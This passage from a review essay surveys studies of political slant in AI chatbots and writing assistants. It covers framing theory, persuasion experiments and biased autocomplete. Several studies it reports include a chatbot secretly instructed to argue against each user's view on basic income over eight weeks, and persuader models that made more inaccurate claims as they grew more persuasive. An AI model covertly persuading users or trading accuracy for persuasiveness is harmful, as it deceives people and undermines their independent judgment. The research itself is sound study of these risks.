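Summaries can also remove slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries by the AI features of Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. They covered 13,777 articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The summaries were broadly accurate, and less politically biased and less negative than the articles. Pastorino and Moosavi compared AI summaries with human summaries instead of with full articles, so the two sets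 of findings are compatible. A summary can leave out a columnist's insults and still be slanted by which facts it puts first.

### How readers accept, negotiate or oppose a message

Entman also pointed out that readers have frames of their own, which may not match the text's. In 1973, the British cultural theorist Stuart Hall had described how this works for television. In Hall's model, producers encode a preferred meaning in a programme, and viewers decode it in one of three ways. They can accept the preferred meaning, negotiate with it by accepting it in general but making exceptions, or oppose it.

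For example, a tenant reading the tenant summary may accept its preferred meaning and conclude that the cap works. A landlord with one flat may negotiate that meaning, agreeing that tenants need protection but thinking that the cap shouldn't apply to her. A builder may oppose that meaning, dismissing "protections" as campaign language and treating the fall in permits as what really matters.

The builder has understood the summary. Researchers testing understanding therefore have to ask readers what a text suggests separately from whether they agree with it. If a reader's opinion doesn't change, an opinion survey can't show whether the reader rejected the message or never noticed it.

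### When the user helps produce the text

A chatbot's user helps shape the text, whereas a television programme is finished before anyone watches it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that writing "illegal" instead of "undocumented" in a question can change the answer. *What Is at Stake?* (Guglielmo, O'Loughlin and Snowball, 2026) presents an adaptation of Hall's model in which an answer combines the user's prompt, the material the chatbot learned from and the developers' instructions. The user's reading of the answer then shapes the next prompt. Someone who accepts the word "protections" may next ask how to extend the protections, and the chatbot will probably build on that wording.

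Guglielmo and colleagues classify prompts and answers by whether they support or oppose the views of a society's dominant groups. They call these views hegemonic, a term for power that rests on consent. This gives four cases of joint production, each of which can lead to a reading that supports or opposes the dominant view.

Suppose the main parties and newspapers in a city assume that the market should set rents, and a user there asks a chatbot for help with a leaflet.

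| User argues for | Chatbot argues for | Reading that supports the dominant view | Reading that opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rents | Market rents | The user becomes surer that the market should set rents | The user, or someone else, reacts against the leaflet and campaigns for a cap |
| Market rents | A cap | The user keeps the old view but has some doubts | The user comes to support a cap |
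| A cap | Market rents | The user drops the idea of a cap | The user rejects the answer and keeps campaigning |
| A cap | A cap | The user backs down under outside pressure, such as from an employer | The user and the chatbot arrive at a new argument for a cap |

Guglielmo and colleagues think the most likely outcome today is that a user who holds the dominant view and a chatbot that expresses it will together reinforce that view. They worry that people treat a chatbot as a "Genius Peer", a friendly expert who is always available, and leave more of their thinking to it as they get tired.

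Guglielmo and colleagues present no data to support the model. They analyse no conversations and leave the question of how common each case is to future research. They say that chatbots designed to oppose dominant views are rare, and that a user and a chatbot are unlikely to oppose such views together. But a chatbot can disagree with a local consensus without being designed to oppose dominant views. Most chat models lean left on questionnaires, so in this city an ordinary chatbot might well argue for a cap.

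Guglielmo and colleagues also assume that a prompt "automatically trains the machine", which is wrong, because a prompt doesn't change the model. Developers may later train on stored conversations, depending on their policies and the user's settings. The cycle of reading and prompting within a conversation doesn't depend on such training. But Guglielmo and colleagues imagine activists coordinating their prompts to shift a chatbot's knowledge, which would require the developer to train on those prompts.

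Guglielmo and colleagues describe the model as a "political invitation" and want people to resist dominant views. They treat users as losing agency when they give in to a chatbot's dominant view and gaining it when they resist. By that standard, a campaigner who abandons the cap after reading sound evidence about housing supply has lost agency. But the campaigner has exercised agency if it means acting on reasons one can inspect and reject.

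"Dominant" doesn't mean right-wing either. In a city where most people and parties support rent control, a landlord who argued with the chatbot would be the one resisting the dominant view. Without the political commitments, the four cases are still a useful reminder to record what the user asked for, what the chatbot added and how the user interpreted it.

### Interpretation and authorship

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of meaning in *Computational hermeneutics*, without the theory of domination. They take three ideas from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation: meaning depends on context, several valid interpretations can coexist, and a text is ambiguous because it has no single fixed meaning that could settle conflicts between interpretations. For example, 600 evictions may look like progress to someone who remembers 900 and like a scandal to someone who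 has just moved from a city with 50, though both have read the figure correctly.

Kommers and colleagues write about AI and culture in general, but their argument also applies to tests of political bias. If readers can reasonably take the same answer in different ways, a single slant score hides those differences. They recommend tests that run over several exchanges, include people and account for context. Not every reading is equally good, since a summary that reports 900 evictions instead of 600 is wrong in any context. But their account is little help when a tenant and a landlord disagree about whether an accurate summary is fair.

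Readers also consider who wrote a text when they interpret it. If a landlords' association signs a leaflet, people know to read it with that in mind. Becker (2026) argues in *Truth, text, and technology* that machine-generated text threatens democratic institutions by displacing two kinds of accountable author: the "human author", whose reading and writing keep a society's basic texts open to change, and the "fictional author", such as the People or the State, in whose name accountable officials produce and interpret those texts. Becker concludes that language models should have only auxiliary roles.

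The argument is most convincing for laws, court judgments and official guidance. If a council published a chatbot's summary as its explanation of the rent cap, tenants would need an official who could explain the summary and take responsibility for mistakes. The argument is less convincing for private questions, because people already learn from unsigned encyclopaedia entries, and a company can be responsible for its chatbot. But a company may be unable to explain why its chatbot's answer opens with evictions, as an editor usually could for an article.

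### Experiments on understanding

Very few experiments have tested how slanted AI summaries affect understanding. The closest test is *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025). The study, run in spring 2024, had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Each person read either edited Wikipedia articles or GPT-4o summaries, which came in default, liberal and conservative versions. After each text, participants answered three factual questions.

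Readers of the default AI summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than readers of Wikipedia. If scores were roughly bell-shaped, the average reader of the AI summaries did better than about 68% of Wikipedia readers. A smaller study of 193 people found the same difference between readers of an AI summary and readers of a blog post by experts. The AI texts had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may explain the result. Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also scored higher than Wikipedia readers, so slant didn't stop people from learning the facts.

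However, the researchers chose questions that readers could answer from every version. This made the comparison fair, but it kept the test from detecting harm from omission. They also didn't ask readers what they thought the texts implied, such as whether the strikers had been justified.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on that point. It appears to report the same experiment, as the events, versions and number of participants are identical. Compared with Wikipedia readers, readers of the liberal version gave more liberal opinions on related issues (by 0.28 SD), and readers of the conservative version gave more conservative ones (by 0.13 SD). Even the default version moved opinions 0.14 SD in the liberal direction. Together, the two papers suggest that people can remember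 the facts correctly and still draw different conclusions, depending on the framing. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) likewise found that summaries stressing harms or benefits affected people's views on debated health topics, but opinions are only indirect evidence of what readers understood.

Omission has a clearer effect on what readers know. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts along a chain of 100 steps, as in the game of telephone. At each step, the model received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts. After the last step, it rewrote the text for a human reader. For each type of text, about 200 people read either the original or this final version.

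| Text | Measure | Original | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article on library renovations | Factual questions answered correctly | 81% | 42% |
| Three views of data privacy | "I understand the issue well" (1–7) | 4.71 | 3.39 |
| Debate over a campus speaker | "Both sides presented fairly" (1–7) | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Debate over a campus speaker | Confidence in own position (1–7) | 5.31 | 4.61 |
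| Debate over a campus speaker | Support for hosting the speaker (1–7) | 4.84 | 4.71 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Most readers of the final version of the library article still knew the cost of the project and the share of residents who supported it, but only 1% could name the councillor who had voted against it. Hedges were among the first things to disappear. Even so, support for the project didn't change significantly.

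A chain of 100 steps is much longer than most users encounter, although most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The library article also shrank from 195 words to about 50, and readers can't recall facts that were cut. The experiment had no human-written summary of the same length, so it can't show whether a person would have left out less.

The losses had no consistent political direction. In texts on housing and the campus speaker, about 19% of the content of arguments in favour survived, and 20% of arguments against. Persuasive arguments survived better than weak ones (25% versus 14%). In *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, Dogkas argues that language models filter out minority interpretations because they favour the most common patterns in their training text. People who hold those interpretations may then lack shared terms to explain their experience, a harm that the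 philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice. Dogkas offers no data, and Ghafouri and Ferrara's results fit this argument only loosely because an argument can be unpersuasive without belonging to a minority.

A direct test of understanding would give people one of the two rent summaries, then ask them to state the figures, explain what the text suggests about the cap, give the best argument on the other side, and name other possible causes of the two trends. It would also need to vary wording and omission separately. He and colleagues changed both at once, because their two fact-checking chatbots differed in sources as well as instructions. Researchers could also ask the same questions after a conversation with a chatbot. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured the political knowledge and confidence of 152 people before and after they talked to a chatbot, and researchers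 could repeat that design with chatbots that lean in opposite directions.

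## Experiments on conversations with slanted chatbots

Many people discuss an issue with a chatbot over several turns instead of reading a single summary. To test whether such conversations change political opinions, researchers ask people for their views, let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. A comparison group talks to a different chatbot or to none.

The chatbots in these experiments differ in their instructions. Suppose a resident asks about rent control. An ordinary model answers with its default lean, whatever slant its training gave it. A model with an assigned lean has hidden instructions to favour one side, such as tenants. A persuader has instructions to change the resident's mind. Experiments with persuaders show how much a chatbot can change people's views when instructed to, which may be much more than an ordinary chatbot does without such instructions.

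### Ordinary models with a default lean

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested how the default political lean of language models affects voters, at a time when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected candidates for president. In the experiment, 695 registered US voters each exchanged five messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed the models to discuss the candidates' policies, but did not ask them to persuade anyone. Before and after the conversation, each voter divided 100 points between the candidates.

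The average share for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Biden's lead among the participants, the paper's best-known figure, grew more, from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But everyone above 50 counts as a full vote in that lead, so an undecided person who moves from 50 to 51 adds a whole vote.

Trump supporters' average score for Biden rose from 8.1 to 10.6, and undecided voters' rose from 50 to 54.2, while Biden supporters' stayed at 93.1. The unchanged average among Biden supporters suggests that random changes alone don't explain the rise among Trump supporters. Scores near the bottom of a scale have more room to rise, and scores near the top have more room to fall, so random changes that raised the Trump supporters' average should also have lowered the Biden supporters' average by a similar amount.

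Potter and colleagues also had 240 people write down their political thoughts without talking to a chatbot. Compared with this group, the conversations raised support for Biden by 1.5 points with Llama, 1.7 with Claude and 2.3 with GPT-4, each with a margin of error of about 1.4. GPT-4 had the largest estimated effect, although an LLM judge rated its messages the least favourable to Biden and Llama's the most. The differences between models are too small to support firm conclusions, but they make it hard to attribute the shift to the models' lean towards Biden. The experiment also did not include a model that discussed the same policies evenly. The best evidence that the lean had an effect is that undecided voters who received more pro-Biden messages tended to move further towards Biden.

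A later experiment suggests the opposite. An early version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reported that 1,500 Americans became 5 percentage points more likely to share a chatbot's position after discussing a policy with it for at least three minutes. The researchers had chosen models with strong positions on the topics discussed. They concluded that models can influence people who are only looking for information.

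The 2026 revision reverses that conclusion. It puts the average shift at 3.5 points and attributes it to conversations in which the researchers told the model to argue for one side. Those conversations moved people over 10 points further than the others. When the model had no such instructions, the researchers detected no effect, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter. A pooled average can hide this difference, because it would still be above 3 points if a third of conversations moved people by 10 points and the rest didn't move them at all.

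The results may differ because Potter and colleagues' models had an unusually strong lean on the question they discussed. In a separate test, 18 models refused 36% of requests to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 17% for Trump's. Ordinary political questions seem to produce less slant. For the revised paper, the researchers put real ChatGPT users' political questions to five newer models and had three LLM judges classify the answers. The judges classified between 64% and 80% of each model's answers as neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were 80% neutral, 18% liberal and 3% conservative. The judges often disagreed, so these shares are approximate, but they suggest that a typical user gets a balanced answer most of the time.

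### A lean assigned in secret

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, supplied the missing comparison by giving the same model different political leans. They recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Participants didn't know there were different versions.

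In the first task, people discussed little-known topics and rated them on a seven-point scale before and after each discussion. Conservatives usually support two of the topics, covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end) and a foreign policy of acting without allies. Liberals usually support the other two, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trade in illegally taken wildlife. The table shows how much each slanted chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger shift in opinion toward its slant, compared with the neutral chatbot. The multipliers come from the paper's regression coefficients.

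| Topics usually supported by | Participants | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Conservatives | Republicans | 2.2 | No clear effect |
| Liberals | Democrats | No clear effect | 4.2 |
| Liberals | Republicans | No clear effect | 4.1 |

The gaps in the table have two likely explanations. Republicans already supported the conservative topics, so the conservative version had little room to increase their support. On the liberal topics, the neutral version moved both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. A neutral explanation can therefore change opinions too. For example, someone who has never heard of the Lacey Act may come to support it just by learning what it does.

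About 81% of participants opened with a question such as "What is covenant marriage?", and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion. The early version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* similarly reports that 3.5% of messages were requests for the chatbot's position. A slanted chatbot can therefore influence people who think they are just looking something up.

In the second task, participants played a mayor who divides money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed their budget to the chatbot, received feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version. This time 48% asked for the model's opinion.

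Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved about 8 percentage points of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved about the same amount the other way. The two versions used similar persuasion techniques but framed their arguments differently, with the conservative one stressing citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices and the liberal one stressing fairness and help for vulnerable residents.

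About 54% of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and their views shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. This comparison is weak because the groups were small and people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, which assigned warnings at random, telling people about a partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive.

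Fisher and colleagues gave their chatbots a much stronger lean than most commercial ones have. The liberal version took a position on every item of the Political Compass Test and the conservative version on 94%, while the neutral version declined to take a position on 76%. The researchers also told the slanted versions what to favour on particular topics, so these versions were more like campaigners than like a chatbot that gives slightly more space to one side. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversations.

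### Models told to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiments on persuasion, with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models available by May 2025 and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a given position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

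People who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points further towards its position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The effect was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 points for Grok 3. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, so a conversation with it was about 50% more effective. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect, so the change was more than a momentary wish to please the researchers.

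Model size and personal information about the user affected persuasiveness less than many people feared. Training a model with ten times as much computation made it about 1.6 points more persuasive, and giving it the personal information added about 0.4. The developer's later training had a larger effect. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size.

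*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In August 2025, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees for state residents by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the chatbots also had a larger effect than an earlier study had estimated for a campaign video. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (19 points), followed by GPT-5 (16), Gemini 3 (15) and Grok 4 (12).

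These effects look about twice as large as those in the British experiments, but most of the difference may come from how opinions were measured. Chen, Kalla and Le counted how many people supported a policy, so someone who moved from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" counted as a complete change. In another experiment, described below, one persuasive conversation moved opinions by 12% of the length of a five-point scale but changed the share of supporters by 21 percentage points.

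All four models in the November experiment were better at moving opponents towards the Democratic position than at moving supporters away from it. This could be because left-leaning models argue better for the left. The two groups also contained different people, so opponents may have been easier to move on these two issues.

### Persuasion through information

Hackenburg and colleagues gave each persuader one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

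The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

This persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. But only 62% of its claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The later training that made this version more persuasive than its predecessor also made it less accurate.

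The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points out of 100) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 1 | 7 |

The last row follows from the two above it. People in the most persuasive conversations heard about four times as many claims but seven times as many inaccurate ones. Few could have checked every claim during a nine-minute chat.

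The false claims themselves don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, its accuracy fell further but its persuasiveness didn't increase. A model that produces many claims may just make more mistakes.

It is less certain that information is the main cause of persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, and a strategy can change other things about a conversation. Some support for the claim comes from Lin and colleagues (2025), who, according to Chen, Kalla and Le, tested 12 models during three elections and found that facts and evidence made the models more persuasive. But they tested this by forbidding some models to use facts, which may have made those models worse at arguing in general.

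Chen, Kalla and Le gave their models the same information instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers weren't more persuasive either. Newer models may already include so much information by default that an instruction to add more has little benefit. If so, the information itself could still be persuasive.

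### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during everyday use.

They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants used the service for four weeks so that they would get used to it. On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

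- 1,422 people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions
- 1,106 people used the normal chatbot
- 632 people used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end

Researchers instructed the covert chatbot to look for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. It was to add one or two sentences for or against basic income where they fitted naturally, at most once per conversation. For example, someone who asked for help with a household budget after losing a job might get the budget, followed by a remark that a basic income would make such shocks easier to bear. A participant who already supported basic income would get a remark against it.

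The researchers chose basic income to make persuasion easy. Most Americans don't have firm views on it, the parties aren't sharply divided over it, and a chatbot can mention it in answering many everyday questions. The researchers also paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

After eight weeks, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The table shows how far each treatment moved their answers in the direction the chatbot argued, with 95% margins of error in brackets.

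| Treatment | Change in attitude (SD) | Change in share supporting $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 points (17 to 25) |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no significant effect and no sign that one was building up.

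### How often the topic arose

The people in the covert group had 92,308 conversations, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's home page, which raised the share who had seen a mention to 60% by the end. Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. On average, each person had only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued the assigned side.

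Because so many people never encountered an argument, the average effect understates the effect on those who did. The covert instruction raised the share of people who encountered at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected opinions only through those arguments, then

effect on people reached = average effect / share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Correcting for low exposure doubles the effect of covert persuasion, which reduces the advantage of open conversation from about tenfold to about fivefold.

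Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the strength of the argument. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Time may matter too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert remark might be weeks old. Among people who had a conversation suited to the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the covert effect was larger, at 0.10 SD. But these people weren't a random sample, so they may have differed in other ways.

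Repeating the argument more often might not have made it more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot more chances to mention basic income heard over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest chances, but their opinions moved no further. The effects were so small, though, that the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

The chatbot argued for basic income more readily than against it. People it was meant to win over had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the topic, compared with 1.8 for those it was meant to turn against the policy. Its criticisms also often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. The models' default lean may have weakened the effect of their covert instructions, although it may simply be easier to suggest a payment than to criticise one when someone mentions money trouble. In open conversations,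 however, the chatbot moved supporters against the policy more than it moved opponents towards it. That is a reason to doubt that chatbots are generally better at persuading people to move left.

Some users noticed the covert persuasion. They rated the chatbot slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations), and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that made its chatbot argue more forcefully to get a larger effect would therefore risk losing users, and could also be caught by anyone who compared the chatbot's answers over time.

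### What this means for everyday slant

Everyday slant differs from covert persuasion in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction.

A default lean can only affect people who discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues found that 0.7% of conversations on their service concerned the midterm elections. They also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At the 5.75% rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on these subjects, spread over many issues.

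Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged and so the hardest to persuade. The other experiments don't clearly support the idea that engaged people are harder to persuade. Potter and colleagues found shifts among both people who followed political news and people who didn't, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports no difference by interest in politics.

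When a user raises a political topic, the chatbot's whole answer is about it, rather than just a passing remark as in a conversation about a household budget. A smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before their main study comes closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half used a version that stressed benefits for mental health and left out harms, and the other half used a balanced version. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks and had almost disappeared nine weeks after the instructions ended, but at week 11 people who had used the slanted version were still less likely to think that scientists consider social media harmful.

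This is probably the best available estimate of the effect of a strongly one-sided answer compared with a balanced one. An ordinary model should have a smaller effect, because most of its answers aren't that one-sided.

A default lean also pushes everyone the same way, so its effects add up across the population. Velez and colleagues' chatbot instead argued against each person's own view, so its effects on supporters and opponents of basic income partly cancelled out. If a popular chatbot leans left, many of its users will already agree with it and have little room to move further, as with the Biden supporters and the Republicans in the earlier experiments. Sycophancy could weaken the effect on the rest, since models often shift towards the views of users who reveal that they disagree.

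Even a small effect could matter across many users. In a two-candidate race,

change in winning margin = 2 × share of voters who ask a chatbot × change in their chance of voting for the favoured candidate

The change in the margin includes a factor of 2 because each person who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Suppose that 8% of voters ask a chatbot about the election, matching the share of adults in Pew Research Center's survey, and that its slant makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to vote for the Democrat. The margin then changes by 2 × 0.08 × 1 = 0.16 percentage points. In a state with five million voters, that is 8,000 votes, enough to decide a very close race but not most others.

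The 1 point in this example is an assumption, and the true figure for voting could be lower, because most people's party preferences are firmer than their views on basic income. If different chatbots lean in opposite directions, as GPT and Grok did when Convovo forced them to choose candidates, some of their effects will also cancel out.

No experiment so far could reliably detect an effect that small. Velez and colleagues barely detected a shift of 0.034 SD with 2,566 people. The number of people required grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a shift of 0.01 SD would take about 12 times as many, or roughly 30,000 people using a chatbot for eight weeks.

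## Experiments on writing with slanted suggestions

People also use language models to write about politics. In a conversation, the user can accept or reject the chatbot's argument, but a writing assistant's slanted suggestion becomes part of the user's own text. Suppose a resident begins a letter to the council with "I think rent control" and the assistant suggests "protects families who have lived here for years". The resident accepts the suggestion with a keystroke and adds a story about a neighbour. The resident has now argued for rent control and may come to regard the argument as their own.

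People lose track of whether ideas came from them or from a chatbot. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, the researchers asked them which ideas and sentences were their own. When people had written their own sentence about an idea produced with the chatbot, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when they had done everything alone. If someone working alone were right 95% of the time (an invented figure), this would reduce their odds from 19:1 to about 1:1, meaning they would be right about half the time. The problems weren't about party politics, and people may remember the source of a political argument better.

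### Autocomplete that takes a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

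In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations and posts by about 0.5, so people didn't fully adopt the views they had written.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. They registered their plans in advance and published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

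*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without AI help. A second saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion of the tests in a survey that also covered unrelated topics, which helped disguise the experiment's purpose.

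On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who had written alone. That is up to about 12% of the scale's length, roughly the effect Velez and colleagues achieved with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The comparison is loose because the topics and questions differed, but the effect is large for software that only suggested ways to finish people's sentences.

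Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect than autocomplete, so information alone doesn't seem to explain the shift. But the timing also differed, since people saw the list once, before they started writing, while autocomplete suggestions kept appearing as they worked out what to say.

About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted no suggested words. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too, but Williams-Ceci's wording, that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, could mean only that they were included in the average. If they did shift as a group, the result is striking, because people who reject every suggestion probably disagree with the assistant more than most. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions.

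In the other experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when a participant wrote "In my view", the assistant suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

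The researchers had measured these people's opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant then moved towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote alone didn't move. This is better evidence than Jakesch and colleagues had, because they asked people about their earlier opinions only after the writing task, when the assistant had already slightly affected their answers.

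### Warnings that didn't work

Roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, so at most about a quarter recognised the slant. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the earlier experiment on social media, 10% of people who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Slant may be easier to recognise in conversation, since about 54% of people who talked to Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots noticed the bias.

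In the four-topic experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, although both should have helped if people were influenced because they didn't notice the slant. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

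DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their strongest warning about partisan bias made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive in conversation. People given that warning argued back more, which they can't do when they are only finishing a sentence. The difference between the two findings may also be smaller than it looks. A 28% reduction in a half-point shift is only 0.14 points, which an experiment with 1,097 people divided into several groups could easily miss. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that warnings don't eliminate the shift, but they might still reduce it a little.

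Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might have to appear alongside each biased suggestion. Naaman, a co-author, avoids the problem by writing down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

### Why opinions move

The researchers' main explanation is that people persuade themselves. In self-persuasion, people change their minds through arguments they produce or develop themselves, and psychologists disagree about how it works. Williams-Ceci mentions three possibilities:

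- Cognitive dissonance: people dislike the mismatch between their opinion and what they wrote, so they adjust the opinion.
- Self-perception: people without a firm view infer their opinion from what they wrote.
- Biased scanning: writing about one side brings its arguments to mind more easily when the survey asks for an opinion.

Dissonance should most affect people who wrote against a firm belief, and self-perception should most affect people who had no firm belief. The effect of biased scanning should fade as people forget the arguments. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these three explanations. The published abstract, which the blog beSpacific reprints, says only that easier access to biased information doesn't fully explain the effect. The preprint's abstract attributed part of the effect to people including biased views in their own writing.

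Another explanation is that people rely too much on the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the effect of co-writing as a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It also mentions anchoring, in which the first suggestion has too much influence on what follows. The posts in Jakesch and colleagues' study fit anchoring fairly well, because the assistant's slant appeared in the first sentence and stayed about equally strong throughout. If a series of good arguments had gradually persuaded the writers, the effect should have grown.

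The shift could also be a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Only about 14% of Jakesch and colleagues' participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, so this probably isn't the main cause. A wish to appear consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just written that standardised tests are fair may hesitate to say the opposite a few minutes later, even if their opinion hasn't changed. Unrelated survey questions can hide a study's purpose, but they don't remove this problem, because participants still remember what they wrote.

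### Reactive writing

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write. They interviewed 19 people from the United States and the United Kingdom immediately after each had written a post about social media with a slanted assistant. In each interview, they played back the writing session, showing the text and suggestions as they had appeared, and paused to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment.

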